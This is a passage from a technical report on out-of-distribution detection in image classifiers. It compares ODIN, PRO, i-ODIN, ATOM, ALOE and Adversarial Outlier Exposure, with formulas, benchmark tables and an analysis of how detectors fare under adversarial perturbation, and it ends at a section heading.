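The selected photos show that a classifier fails on scenes that a camera can record. *Natural Adversarial Examples* is part of the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which calls such failures a practical problem rather than a theoretical one. The photos can also differ from the training data in ways that a small perturbation cannot produce, such as an unusual pose or a different background. They cannot show how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded the photos it handled correctly.

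A gradient perturbation allows a more controlled comparison than selected photos do. The original and perturbed images differ only by a known perturbation, so it must have caused any change in the output. Two selected photos usually differ in object, pose, lighting and background at once. To find out whether a feeder causes the label "hummingbird", a researcher would have to edit the feeder out or find a closely matched photo without one.

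Researchers can compute a new adversarial perturbation for every network, whereas ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photos that particular ResNet-50 models misclassified. A detector can also use the gradient from which the perturbation is computed, during training or when scoring a test image.

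## ODIN and PRO: perturbing the test input before scoring it

ODIN and PRO both perturb a test image before scoring it. ODIN takes one small step that raises the classifier's confidence, while PRO takes several steps that lower it. Both use an ordinary trained classifier and don't change its parameters.

### How ODIN scores an image

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, start with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

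S(x; T) = max_c exp(f_c(x)/T) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

They then compute the gradient of log S with respect to the image and move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The detector computes S(x̃; T) and accepts the image as ID if the result is above a threshold. The perturbation resembles FGSM with the opposite aim, since it strengthens the class the classifier already predicts. The classifier still labels the original image, so its accuracy doesn't change.

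The temperature can change which images score highest. At T = 1, the score depends mostly on the top logit's lead over the second-highest logit. At T = 1000, it depends almost entirely on the average lead over all the other classes. Suppose the top logit for a photo of a dog is 1 above "cat" and 9 above "truck", while the top logit for an OOD image is 4 above both of the others. At T = 1, the dog scores 0.73 and the OOD image 0.96. At T = 1000, the dog scores higher because its average lead is 5, while the OOD image's is 4. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real dog photo, whose "dog" logit was close to "cat" but far above the vehicle classes.

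### Why ID confidence should rise more

For a small step, the change in log S is approximately the gradient multiplied by the step, value by value, and summed. Each gradient entry multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. An image on a steeper slope gains more. Suppose an ID and an OOD image both score 0.60, with gradient sums of 100 and 50. With ε = 0.001, the scores rise to about 0.66 and 0.63, and the detector can now separate them.

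The formula doesn't explain why ID images should have steeper slopes. Liang and colleagues observed this in experiments, where CIFAR-10 photos had larger gradient sums than most OOD images, even when the images compared had equal scores. The approximation also becomes inaccurate for large ε, and they found that detection then gets worse.

### The original results

In 2017 ODIN was a large improvement over maximum softmax probability. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped photos from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It helped much less when the OOD images resembled the training data. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, it cut FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was the OOD set, FPR95 hardly changed, falling from 81.8% to 81.4%.

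Most of the improvement seems to come from the temperature. For cropped scenes from LSUN, the best ε on this network was zero, so settings tuned on those scenes should amount to temperature scaling alone. Liang and colleagues also tried those settings on the other test sets:

| OOD test set | Maximum softmax probability, FPR95 | Settings tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN with its own tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
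| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

On these three sets, temperature scaling accounts for roughly 80% to 90% of the drop in FPR95. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also concludes that temperature scaling generally separates the scores more than the perturbation does.

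The last column also depends on outliers that a real detector would not have. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD test set and used them to choose T and one of 21 step sizes for that set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives each test set its own ε, and proposes a way to choose ε without OOD data. In the original experiments, settings tuned on one set usually worked almost as well on the others, but those sets were mostly small images of scenes and objects, or random noise.

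### PRO searches for the lowest confidence nearby

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the opposite observation, that a small perturbation lowers the confidence of OOD images more than that of ID images. For an OOD score s, where higher means more ID-like, their method PRO aims to compute the lowest score within a small budget:

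s*(x) = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of s(x + δ)

It approximates this in four steps:

1. Score the original image and record the result.
2. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Score the new image, record the result, and repeat from step 2 until n steps are complete.
4. Return the lowest of the n + 1 recorded scores.

The records are necessary because a step can overshoot and raise the score, as often happened with OOD images when the step was large. The method does not project the perturbation back into the budget, so n steps can change a pixel value by as much as n · ε.

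Chen and colleagues applied PRO to four scores, including maximum softmax probability, a temperature-scaled version of it, and generalised entropy (GEN), which measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are across the classes.

With n steps, PRO needs n + 1 forward passes and n gradient computations per image, compared with one forward pass for maximum softmax probability. ODIN needs two forward passes and one gradient. The listed CIFAR-10 settings use between one and five steps, and the search goes up to seven. Even if a gradient takes only as much computation as a forward pass, seven steps require about 15 times as much as the unperturbed score.

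### ODIN and PRO on the same benchmark

OpenOOD is a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same networks and test sets. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, with FPR95 before AUROC. The temperature listed for the last column is 1000, as in most of the original ODIN experiments.

| OOD test set | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | PRO | PRO with temperature |
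|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.08% / 87.19% | 77.00% / 82.18% | 38.22% / 88.18% | 41.92% / 88.94% |
| TinyImageNet | 43.27% / 88.87% | 75.38% / 83.55% | 32.20% / 90.03% | 32.63% / 91.31% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 23.64% / 92.63% | 23.82% / 95.24% | 28.73% / 91.00% | 24.71% / 93.41% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.82% / 91.46% | 68.61% / 84.58% | 22.34% / 92.35% | 20.76% / 93.96% |
| Average of six sets | 37.21% / 89.83% | 63.81% / 86.26% | 31.38% / 90.06% | 31.86% / 91.48% |

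ODIN now performs far worse than the score it was designed to improve. Tuning may explain part of this. OpenOOD chooses the settings on a separate validation set of outliers, and *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) reports that it tries only two step sizes for ODIN, 0.0014 and 0.0028. Neither is zero, and several of the best step sizes in the original experiments were smaller than both. On ImageNet, ODIN cuts FPR95 from 51.45% to 43.96% when the OOD images are very different from the training data, but raises it from 65.68% to 72.50% when they are more similar.

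PRO's largest gains on CIFAR-10 are on the similar images that ODIN handles badly. But KNN, which scores inputs by nearest-neighbour distance, has a lower average FPR95 (27.52%) than any version of PRO on these ordinary classifiers.

Chen and colleagues gave a short argument for expecting PRO to work better on robust classifiers. If adversarial training keeps the average worst-case loss, −log p(y | x), on ID images below L, then the lowest confidence within the perturbation budget is at least exp(−L) on average, or about 0.82 when L = 0.2. OOD images have no such guarantee, but their confidence won't necessarily fall.

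They tested this on four networks from RobustBench, a collection of robust models. They describe these networks as adversarially trained, but chose them mainly for accuracy on images corrupted by, for example, noise or blur, so the results are weak evidence about adversarial training as this report defines it. The table gives average FPR95 over the same six test sets.

| CIFAR-10 network | Maximum softmax probability → with PRO | GEN → with PRO |
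|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.21% → 31.38% | 41.04% → 29.60% |
| LRR | 32.85% → 26.36% | 42.85% → 19.82% |
| AugMix | 25.19% → 25.13% | 24.23% → 23.92% |
| LRR-CARD-Deck (several networks combined) | 21.41% → 23.09% | 21.42% → 23.91% |
| Binary-CARD-Deck (several networks combined) | 25.15% → 29.12% | 25.15% → 27.21% |

The 19.82% on LRR is better than KNN's 30.04% on the same network. On the other three networks, PRO barely changes FPR95 or raises it, although AUROC sometimes improves slightly.

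PRO also helps less when there are more classes. With an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier and similar OOD images, it raised the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability from 54.80% to 56.10%, while AUROC rose from 80.27% to 80.78%. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 65.68% to 65.0% on similar images and rose from 51.45% to 52.87% on very different ones. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation changed ID confidence more in networks with more classes, which removes the difference that PRO relies on.

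### Why steps in opposite directions can both help

With two classes, dividing the logits by T changes neither the order of the scores nor the direction of the step. Let z be the top logit minus the other, and let a be the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z's input gradient. A small step of size ε ranks images by z + ε·a if it raises the score and by z − ε·a if it lowers it. If a is larger on average for ID images, the upward step widens the average difference between ID and OOD images, and the downward step narrows it by the same amount. The two methods must therefore differ in something other than the sign of the step.

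One difference is the network. Slopes depend on how a network was trained, and the 2017 experiments used DenseNets, while OpenOOD uses ResNet-18s. Slopes also depend on the test set. In the OpenOOD results above, ODIN raises AUROC on MNIST and lowers it on SVHN, while PRO without temperature does the reverse, as one would expect if OOD slopes are shallow on MNIST and steep on SVHN. However, ODIN also changes the temperature, which could explain part of the difference.

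The choice of score also affects how stable an image looks. With two classes, the slope of a confidence p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit lead, so for the same logit slope, confidence changes 90 times faster at 0.90 than at 0.999. Many ID images have confidences close to 1, so they look very stable if we measure changes in probability, as Chen and colleagues did. This flattening doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve detection by itself in a two-class problem. With many classes, temperature changes both the order and the gradient. Flattening still can't be the whole explanation, because PRO also works at the high temperature that ODIN uses.

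ODIN and PRO could both separate the same ID and OOD images, despite stepping in opposite directions, because they take different numbers of steps. Suppose PRO's first downward step lowers an ID image's logit lead by 0.5 and each of the next four lowers it by 0.1, while every step lowers an OOD image's lead by 0.3. After five steps, the ID image has lost 0.9 and the OOD image 1.5, so PRO separates them. ODIN also separates them, because the slope near the original images is steeper for the ID image, and one upward step of the same size adds about 0.5 to its lead and 0.3 to the OOD image's. Researchers could test how often this happens by running both methods on one network with the same temperature and step size and recording the score after every step.

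### i-ODIN changes a single value

Regmi's paper on the training method ASCOOD also proposes a variant of ODIN called i-ODIN. i-ODIN computes ODIN's gradient but perturbs only the colour-channel values with the largest gradient entries. Changing only one value in the image worked best. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 77.00% with ODIN to 61.33% with i-ODIN, and AUROC rose from 82.18% to 86.87%. On ImageNet, average FPR95 on similar OOD images fell from 72.50% to 67.51%.

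The improvement may come from removing nearly all of the perturbation, although Regmi attributes it to concentrating on the most relevant features. To first order, ODIN raises log S by ε times the sum of all 3,072 absolute gradient entries, and i-ODIN raises it by ε times the largest one. Even if that entry is 50 times the average, i-ODIN keeps less than 2% of ODIN's effect for the same ε. Its FPR95 of 61.33% is also close to those Regmi lists on the same test for two scores with no perturbation, which are both better, at 53.08% for maximum softmax probability and 55.81% for temperature scaling. Comparing i-ODIN with ODIN at ε = 0, or with a change to one randomly chosen value, would show whether the choice of value matters.

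i-ODIN gave no improvement over ODIN on Waterbirds or CelebA. Regmi calls these cases trivial because they have only two classes. But two classes also make ODIN easier to interpret. The temperature can't change the order of the scores, so any difference between ODIN and maximum softmax probability should come from the perturbation. On ordinary OOD test sets, Regmi reports that ODIN raised average AUROC from 96.69% to 99.69% for the CelebA classifier and from 79.84% to 85.15% for the Waterbirds classifier. For Waterbirds, however, average FPR95 rose from 50.87% to 68.95%, because ODIN accepted every image in two of the five test sets. The perturbation does carry some information about whether an image is OOD, but these test sets were not chosen to share a spurious feature with the training data, as photos of empty water do.

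### A photo of empty water

The two-feature classifier from the background section, with logit 1 · bird + 2 · background, shows how the step affects a spurious OOD input. With ε = 0.1, both methods change each feature by 0.1, so the logit moves by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, away from zero for ODIN and towards zero for PRO. The table gives the logit's size and the resulting confidence.

| Input | Original | One ODIN step | One PRO step |
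|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3.0, 0.95 | 3.3, 0.96 | 2.7, 0.94 |
| Empty water | 2.0, 0.88 | 2.3, 0.91 | 1.7, 0.85 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.0, 0.73 | 1.3, 0.79 | 0.7, 0.67 |

The order stays the same in every column, and the empty water still scores as more ID-like than a real waterbird on land. Two thirds of each change comes from the background, whether or not the photo contains a bird. The perturbed score does not show which input lacks a core feature.

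i-ODIN would change only the background here, because it has the larger weight. This contradicts the assumption behind the method, since Regmi argues that gradients are larger on the pixels of the class object. With the finer background units used earlier, i-ODIN would change only the bird.

A real network is nonlinear, so its slopes can differ between images. Suppose it responds to small changes in the bird feature only when a bird is already present. One ODIN step would then add 0.3 to the waterbird on water but only 0.2 to the empty water, widening the difference between them from 1.0 to 1.1. A PRO step would narrow it to 0.9. ODIN would detect the empty water slightly better, but because the network doesn't respond to the bird feature there, not because the step had isolated the background. After the ODIN step, the waterbird on land would still score lower than the empty water, at 1.3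 compared with 2.2.

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested spurious OOD inputs, and their scores reduce the response of the whole image to one number, so they don't show which feature caused it. The outline of each bird in Waterbirds is known, so a researcher could perturb only the bird or only the background and compare the effect on real waterbirds and empty scenes. Random perturbations of the same size would be a useful control. Chen and colleagues plotted confidence along random directions around four ID and four OOD images and found it steadier around the ID images there too, so some of the stability that PRO measures may not depend on the adversarial direction.

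## From ATOM to Adversarial Outlier Exposure: training on perturbed outliers

ODIN and PRO use the gradient at test time. Other methods use it during training to perturb outliers so that their scores become more ID-like, and train the classifier to reject the perturbed images.

Once a classifier rejects an outlier, the loss on that outlier is close to its minimum, and further training on it changes little. Perturbing the outlier raises the loss again. Training on the perturbed outlier also teaches the classifier to reject nearby images, because a classifier that rejects the worst perturbation within a budget also rejects all the others. PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so this isn't guaranteed in practice.

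### Noise, web images and mined outliers

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) started from noise, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network is linear, so the gaps between its logits usually keep growing and the confidence approaches 1. Their training method, ACET, adds a penalty for confidence near noise images z:

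E_ID[ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · E_noise[ max_{δ ∈ S} max_c log p(c | z + δ) ]

The inner maximum finds the nearby image with the highest confidence, and training then lowers that confidence.

ALOE uses real images as outliers and perturbs the ID images too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give its objective as follows (this is a different Chen from the one behind PRO):

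E_ID[ max_{δ ∈ S} −log p(y | x + δ) ] + λ · E_outliers[ max_{δ ∈ S} −(1/K) Σ_c log p(c | x′ + δ) ]

The right-hand term is the outlier exposure loss with a maximum in front of it. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. The main experiments used an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 1/255.

The same group then changed how the outliers are chosen. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, leave the ID images unperturbed and add an extra class, K + 1, for outliers:

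E_ID[ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · E_mined[ max_{δ ∈ S} −log p(K+1 | x′ + δ) ]

The probability of class K + 1 also serves as the OOD score, with higher values meaning more OOD. Before each pass through the training data, ATOM selects its outliers in three steps:

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the collection.
2. Rank them by the current probability of class K + 1, with the most ID-like images first.
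3. Skip a share q of the ranking and keep the next 100,000 images.

ATOM used q = 0.125 for CIFAR-10, so it skipped the 50,000 most ID-like images, and q = 0.5 for CIFAR-100. Skipping is necessary because a large web collection contains near-duplicates of the training images, which the classifier should not learn to reject. With a cleaner collection derived from ImageNet, q = 0 worked best.

Chen and colleagues also analyse outlier mining in a simple model, where the ID data follow a normal distribution in d dimensions and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. The detector needs a number of ID examples proportional to d/γ² to place the ball accurately enough, where γ measures the gap between ID and OOD data. With enough outliers near the boundary, it needs only a number proportional to d/γ⁴. For d = 10,000 and γ = d^(1/8), the outliers reduce the number of ID examples needed from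 about 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof supports training on outliers near the boundary, but the model has no core or spurious features.

### What the perturbation adds on ordinary images

Chen and colleagues tested mining and perturbation separately. The table gives average FPR95 over six OOD test sets, first on ordinary OOD images and then on OOD images perturbed to make the detector score them as ID. The ID images are unperturbed in both cases.

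| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, perturbed | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain outlier exposure | 3.66% | 99.94% | 49.21% | 100.00% |
| Random outliers, perturbed | 2.65% | 44.31% | 51.50% | 70.33% |
| Mined outliers, unperturbed | 1.87% | 99.90% | 36.94% | 99.97% |
| Mined outliers, perturbed (ATOM) | 1.69% | 20.55% | 32.30% | 38.72% |

Perturbing the training outliers makes a very large difference under attack, but on ordinary images it improves the mined version by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 points on CIFAR-100. Mining and the source of the outliers matter more there. Replacing the web images with the ImageNet collection cut ATOM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 32.30% to 15.49%.

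ALOE's results are less consistent. Chen and colleagues compared it with a version that perturbs the ID images but not the outliers. On ordinary images, perturbing the outliers as well lowered FPR95 from 10.46% to 5.47% for CIFAR-10 but raised it from 60.00% to 61.99% for CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure without any perturbation did better than ALOE on both datasets, at 4.47% and 56.49%.

ATOM also helped against changes it was not trained on. In one test, the attacker makes 75 versions of each OOD image with blur, noise and similar corruptions, then submits the most ID-like one. On CIFAR-10, ATOM's FPR95 was 25.26%, compared with 56.25% for plain outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 it was 93.15%, so the detector accepted nearly every OOD image as ID.

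### Adversarial Outlier Exposure

Botschen and colleagues wanted a cheaper method that improves detection of ordinary OOD images too. Adversarial Outlier Exposure (AOE) doesn't require a collection of real outliers. They sampled about 10,000 images from BigGAN, an image generator that they had trained only on the ID data, using settings that give unrealistic images. AOE perturbs each one with a single step:

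x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ E(x))

It then applies the ordinary outlier exposure loss to x̂ and leaves the ID images unperturbed. The procedure starts from a trained classifier and takes ten passes through the training data, with most of the improvement coming in the first three.

Differentiating the energy shows what the step does:

∇ₓ E(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) ∇ₓ f_c(x)

Moving against this gradient raises the logits, giving the most weight to the classes that already have the highest probability. The perturbed images do not look like members of those classes, even when ε is large. As with other perturbations against ordinary networks, nobody can tell by looking whether the step strengthened a core or a spurious feature.

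The perturbation step and the outlier exposure loss do not quite match, because only the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. A perturbed outlier can look more ID-like to an energy detector without increasing the training loss. Botschen and colleagues say that training moves perturbed outliers to higher energy, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

### How much of the gain comes from the gradient

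Botschen and colleagues trained a control classifier on the same outliers with Gaussian noise added instead of the gradient step, a control that many papers on adversarial directions lack. The table lists AUROC and then FPR95 for the energy score, averaged over eight OOD test sets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 86.9% / 43.7% | 81.8% / 47.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.8% / 28.9% | 84.4% / 42.4% |
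| Outlier exposure with noise | 96.6% / 16.3% | 91.1% / 31.2% |
| AOE | 96.8% / 16.0% | 93.7% / 24.7% |

On CIFAR-10, noise gives nearly all of the improvement over plain outlier exposure, and the gradient adds 0.2 points of AUROC. On CIFAR-100, noise accounts for about 63% of the drop in FPR95, and the gradient lowers FPR95 by a further 6.5 points. With maximum softmax probability as the score, the gradient lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by only 1.5 points, from 43.5% to 42.0%.

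The paper writes ε as the variance of the noise in the control, so at ε = 0.5 a typical noise perturbation is about 1.4 times as long as the gradient step in the ℓ2 norm. This probably doesn't explain the difference on CIFAR-100, because AOE did better across the whole range of ε tested. The test sets are a larger concern, because two of the eight consist of pure noise, which may favour a classifier trained on noisy outliers. The error bars show variation between test sets, not between training runs, so small differences are hard to judge.

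A classifier trained without outliers can also come close to these results with a better detection score. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 95.6% and an FPR95 of 17.0%. On CIFAR-100, ViM, a score that combines features and logits, reached an AUROC of 90.1% and an FPR95 of 31.1%, about the same as with training on noisy outliers.

Detection improved as ε increased, then levelled off and got slightly worse. The main experiments used ε = 0.5. The paper does not state the pixel scale, but on a scale from 0 to 1 this would be about 16 times the usual adversarial-training budget of 8/255. AOE slightly lowered accuracy on ID images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.5% with both ordinary training and plain outlier exposure, 75.0% with noise alone, and 74.8% with AOE. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 94.6% with ordinary training to 94.4% with AOE.

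Training with PGD, which finds stronger perturbations, consistently gave worse detection than training with the single step. This makes it less likely that the adversarial direction itself explains the results. If AOE worked because it located the most ID-like version of each outlier, PGD should have done at least as well. PGD's outliers may instead be too hard to learn from. ATOM's most ID-like candidates were also harmful, but because some of them really were ID images.

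They also tried perturbing ID images to raise their energy while training the classifier to keep it low. This made performance significantly worse, although they give no figures. The perturbation may have weakened genuine evidence for the class, so that the classifier had to treat images with less of that evidence as ID, but this is only a guess. ALOE perturbs ID images for a different purpose, to make them harder to classify, and it also did worse on ordinary images than plain outlier exposure.

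### A linear model of what perturbed outliers do

*Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park et al., 2021) offers a theory of why such training might help. The theory concerns accuracy and robustness rather than OOD detection, but the paper's training objective is almost the same as ALOE's.

They use a fixed set of features and a linear classifier with two classes. Feature 1 is robust, and the rest are non-robust. In the ID data, all of them have means that follow the label. In the outliers, the robust feature has mean zero, while the non-robust features still vary together:

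z_1 ~ N(0, v²)

z_k ~ N(η·q, 1), for every k > 1

Here q is +1 or −1 at random, and η is the strength of the non-robust features. The assumption is that outliers share the non-robust features of the trained classes but not the robust one. A picture of a house number, for example, may contain a fine texture that the classifier associates with trucks.

The classifier trains on these outliers with a target probability of 0.5 for each class. An attacker first perturbs every outlier to make the prediction more confident, which moves each feature that has a positive weight by λ in the direction q. If the classifier's predictions on the perturbed outliers are close to 0 or 1, the expected gradients of the loss are

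∂L/∂w_1 ≈ λ/2

∂L/∂w_k ≈ (η + λ)/2, for every k > 1

Gradient descent subtracts these amounts, so all the weights shrink, and the non-robust ones shrink faster. If w_1 starts at zero, the attacker has no reason to move feature 1, and its gradient is zero.

In these formulas, the perturbation adds the same λ/2 to every gradient. The gradients for the non-robust weights are larger by η/2, which comes from the features that the outliers already contained. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, the non-robust weights shrink 11 times as fast as the robust one. With λ = 1, they shrink only twice as fast. A larger perturbation therefore shrinks all the weights faster, but less selectively. Lee and colleagues note that training on outliers also reduces the robust weight, so the loss on ID data has to restore it.

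Their experiments are consistent with the idea that very different images share non-robust features. Adding house numbers as outliers during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 50.41% to 53.70%, and adding images of *Simpsons* characters raised it to 53.88%. Against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, even web images raised accuracy only from 48.29% to 49.98%.

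### From non-robust to spurious features

In the linear argument, any feature, robust or not, loses weight if it varies in the outliers while the core feature is absent. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for "undesirable" features in general, without any perturbation. The result can cover spurious features too, as long as the outliers contain them. For a bird classifier, photos of empty water and empty land would meet this condition.

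The two-feature classifier from the background section, logit = 1 · bird + 2 · background, illustrates the condition. Suppose the target is 0.5 and each perturbation moves both features by 0.5 in the direction that raises confidence. The table gives the gradient for each weight and the ratio of the background weight to the bird weight after one update with a learning rate of 1. Before the update, this ratio is 2.

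| Outliers | Gradient, bird | Gradient, background | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty water and empty land | 0 | 0.38 | 1.62 |
| Empty water and empty land, perturbed | 0.24 | 0.71 | 1.69 |
| Blank images, perturbed | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.19 |

Training on unperturbed scenes reduces only the background weight. Perturbing the scenes reduces that weight faster but also reduces the bird weight. The blank images contain neither feature, so their effect comes entirely from the perturbation, which leaves the classifier relying relatively more on the background. The loss on ID images can't correct this, because the bird and background features have the same value in every ID image.

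Real perturbations don't necessarily change every feature equally, and under a per-pixel budget they may change a large background more than a bird. But the example shows that the method can learn little from outliers without the spurious feature, however the attacker perturbs them. BigGAN may sometimes generate blue sky without a plane, which would be a useful outlier for CIFAR-10. Botschen and colleagues do not measure whether it does, and none of their test sets shows a trained class's usual background without the class object.

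On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Lee and colleagues found that scene photos from Places raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 49.00% to 59.86%, compared with 55.34% for pictures of objects without backgrounds. Scenes may have helped because they share backgrounds with the training photos, but Lee and colleagues suggest that complex images contain more non-robust features. Testing the three kinds of training from the noise comparison on empty Waterbirds scenes would give a more direct answer.

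### How detectors fare under attack

Training on perturbed outliers might be worthwhile even if it only slightly improves detection on ordinary images, as long as it protects the detector from deliberate attacks. The results depend on what the attacker knows, which images they may change, and how much they may change them.

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) studies strong pretrained detectors that were not trained on outliers. The attacker knows the network, changes each pixel of an OOD image by at most 1/255, and leaves the ID images unchanged. The detectors must separate CIFAR-100 (ID) from CIFAR-10 (OOD), with 128 CIFAR-10 images attacked.

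| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |

Under attack, three of the four detectors usually ranked a perturbed OOD image as more ID-like than a real ID image. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training data, resisted the attack better. Averaging two networks raised the AUROC under attack further, to 78.64%.

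Two attacks with the same per-pixel budget can differ greatly in strength if they change images of different sizes. The network enlarges each 32 by 32 image to 384 by 384, and the attacker in the table changes the enlarged version, which has 144 times as many pixels. When Fort allowed changes only to the small original, the Mahalanobis distance kept an AUROC of 93.11%.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2022) tested defences as well as ordinary detectors. The attacker uses PGD directly on the OOD score, with a budget of 8/255, and may change the ID images, the OOD images or both. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

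| Detector | No attack | Attack on ID | Attack on OOD | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy, and OpenMax is a score that allows for an unknown class. Every method before ATD fell below chance when the attacker could change both ID and OOD images, though several stayed above chance when the attacker could change only one kind. ATOM never trained on perturbed ID images, so it unsurprisingly failed when the attacker changed them. It also fell below chance under the attack on OOD images that it was designed to resist.

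Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose ATD, a defence that trains a separate network to tell ID from OOD using the features of a robust classifier. Its training outliers are real food photos and feature vectors from a generator that trains alongside the detector. ATD perturbs the ID images and the food photos but not the generated outliers. In a version that generated images rather than features, perturbing the generated images lowered AUROC from 92.3% to 91.6% without an attack and from 56.0% to 54.6% with attacks on both ID and OOD inputs.

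This seems to contradict AOE, which perturbs only generated images, but the two methods use different generators. AOE's BigGAN images are fixed before it starts, whereas ATD's generator keeps changing to fool the detector, so its outliers are already adversarial. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspect that these constant changes make a further perturbation too difficult to learn from.

*RODEO* (2025) addresses these failures by improving the outliers. It uses a text-to-image model to generate varied outliers that resemble the ID data without belonging to it, then combines outlier exposure with adversarial training. The paper reports better detection, especially under attack, which agrees with ATOM's results that choosing outliers near the boundary is important.

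### Attacks on the classifier instead of the detector

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) examine 16 detectors that work on a trained classifier without retraining it. The attacker changes an ID image so that the classifier mislabels it, and the detector should then flag the image. They rate only the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version as partly robust.

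This reverses the aim of the ALOE experiments. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly perturbed photo of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so a robust detector should accept it as ID. When they attacked the classifier with a budget of 1/255, their CIFAR-10 detectors flagged 4% to 13% of the perturbed images, which they consider good behaviour. The same detectors would have failed by the standard of Lorenz and colleagues. A claim that a detector is "robust" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was attacked and how the detector should respond.

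The target also matters when an attack is meant to measure a detector's weakness. OSAD, a defence that trains on perturbed ID images, had an AUROC of 81.3% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the classifier and 54.4% when they attacked the detector.

### What the one-step test of AOE leaves open

Botschen and colleagues tested AOE's robustness with a single FGSM step on the OOD images. AOE stayed above chance at every perturbation budget up to 1, while plain outlier exposure fell below chance on some test sets once the budget exceeded 0.75.

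The result for plain outlier exposure suggests that this attack is weak. When Chen and colleagues attacked both ID and OOD images with ten small steps, a budget of only 1/255 reduced outlier exposure's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 98.54% to 25.13%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the networks and outliers differ and Chen and colleagues also attacked the ID images, but the budgets differ greatly.

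A single large step can jump past nearby images that would fool the detector. AOE also trains on single steps, so the classifier may have learned to resist them without becoming robust to a multi-step search. The attack is also weak because it raises the outlier exposure loss, while the detector uses the energy. An attacker who lowered the energy directly could also shift all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the loss.

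AOE has therefore not been shown to be robust against an attacker who uses PGD on the energy itself, or one who perturbs ID images so that the detector rejects them. Testing the second attack is especially relevant because ATOM performed poorly on attacked ID images, and AOE also leaves its ID training images unperturbed.

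## Adversarial examples of training images as stand-ins for outliers

AOE and ATOM perturb existing outliers, but a developer may have no suitable outliers to start from. Web photos, for instance, are of little use for finding out what could go wrong with a classifier of medical scans. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes reliance on natural outliers as a limitation of outlier exposure, and adds that generating varied outliers distinct from the ID data is still hard.

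Training images are always available, and an attack can turn each one into an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are close to the in-distribution data by construction. But according to *RODEO*, useful outliers should also be conceptually different from that data, and a slightly perturbed photo of a cat still shows a cat.

### An extra class for adversarial examples

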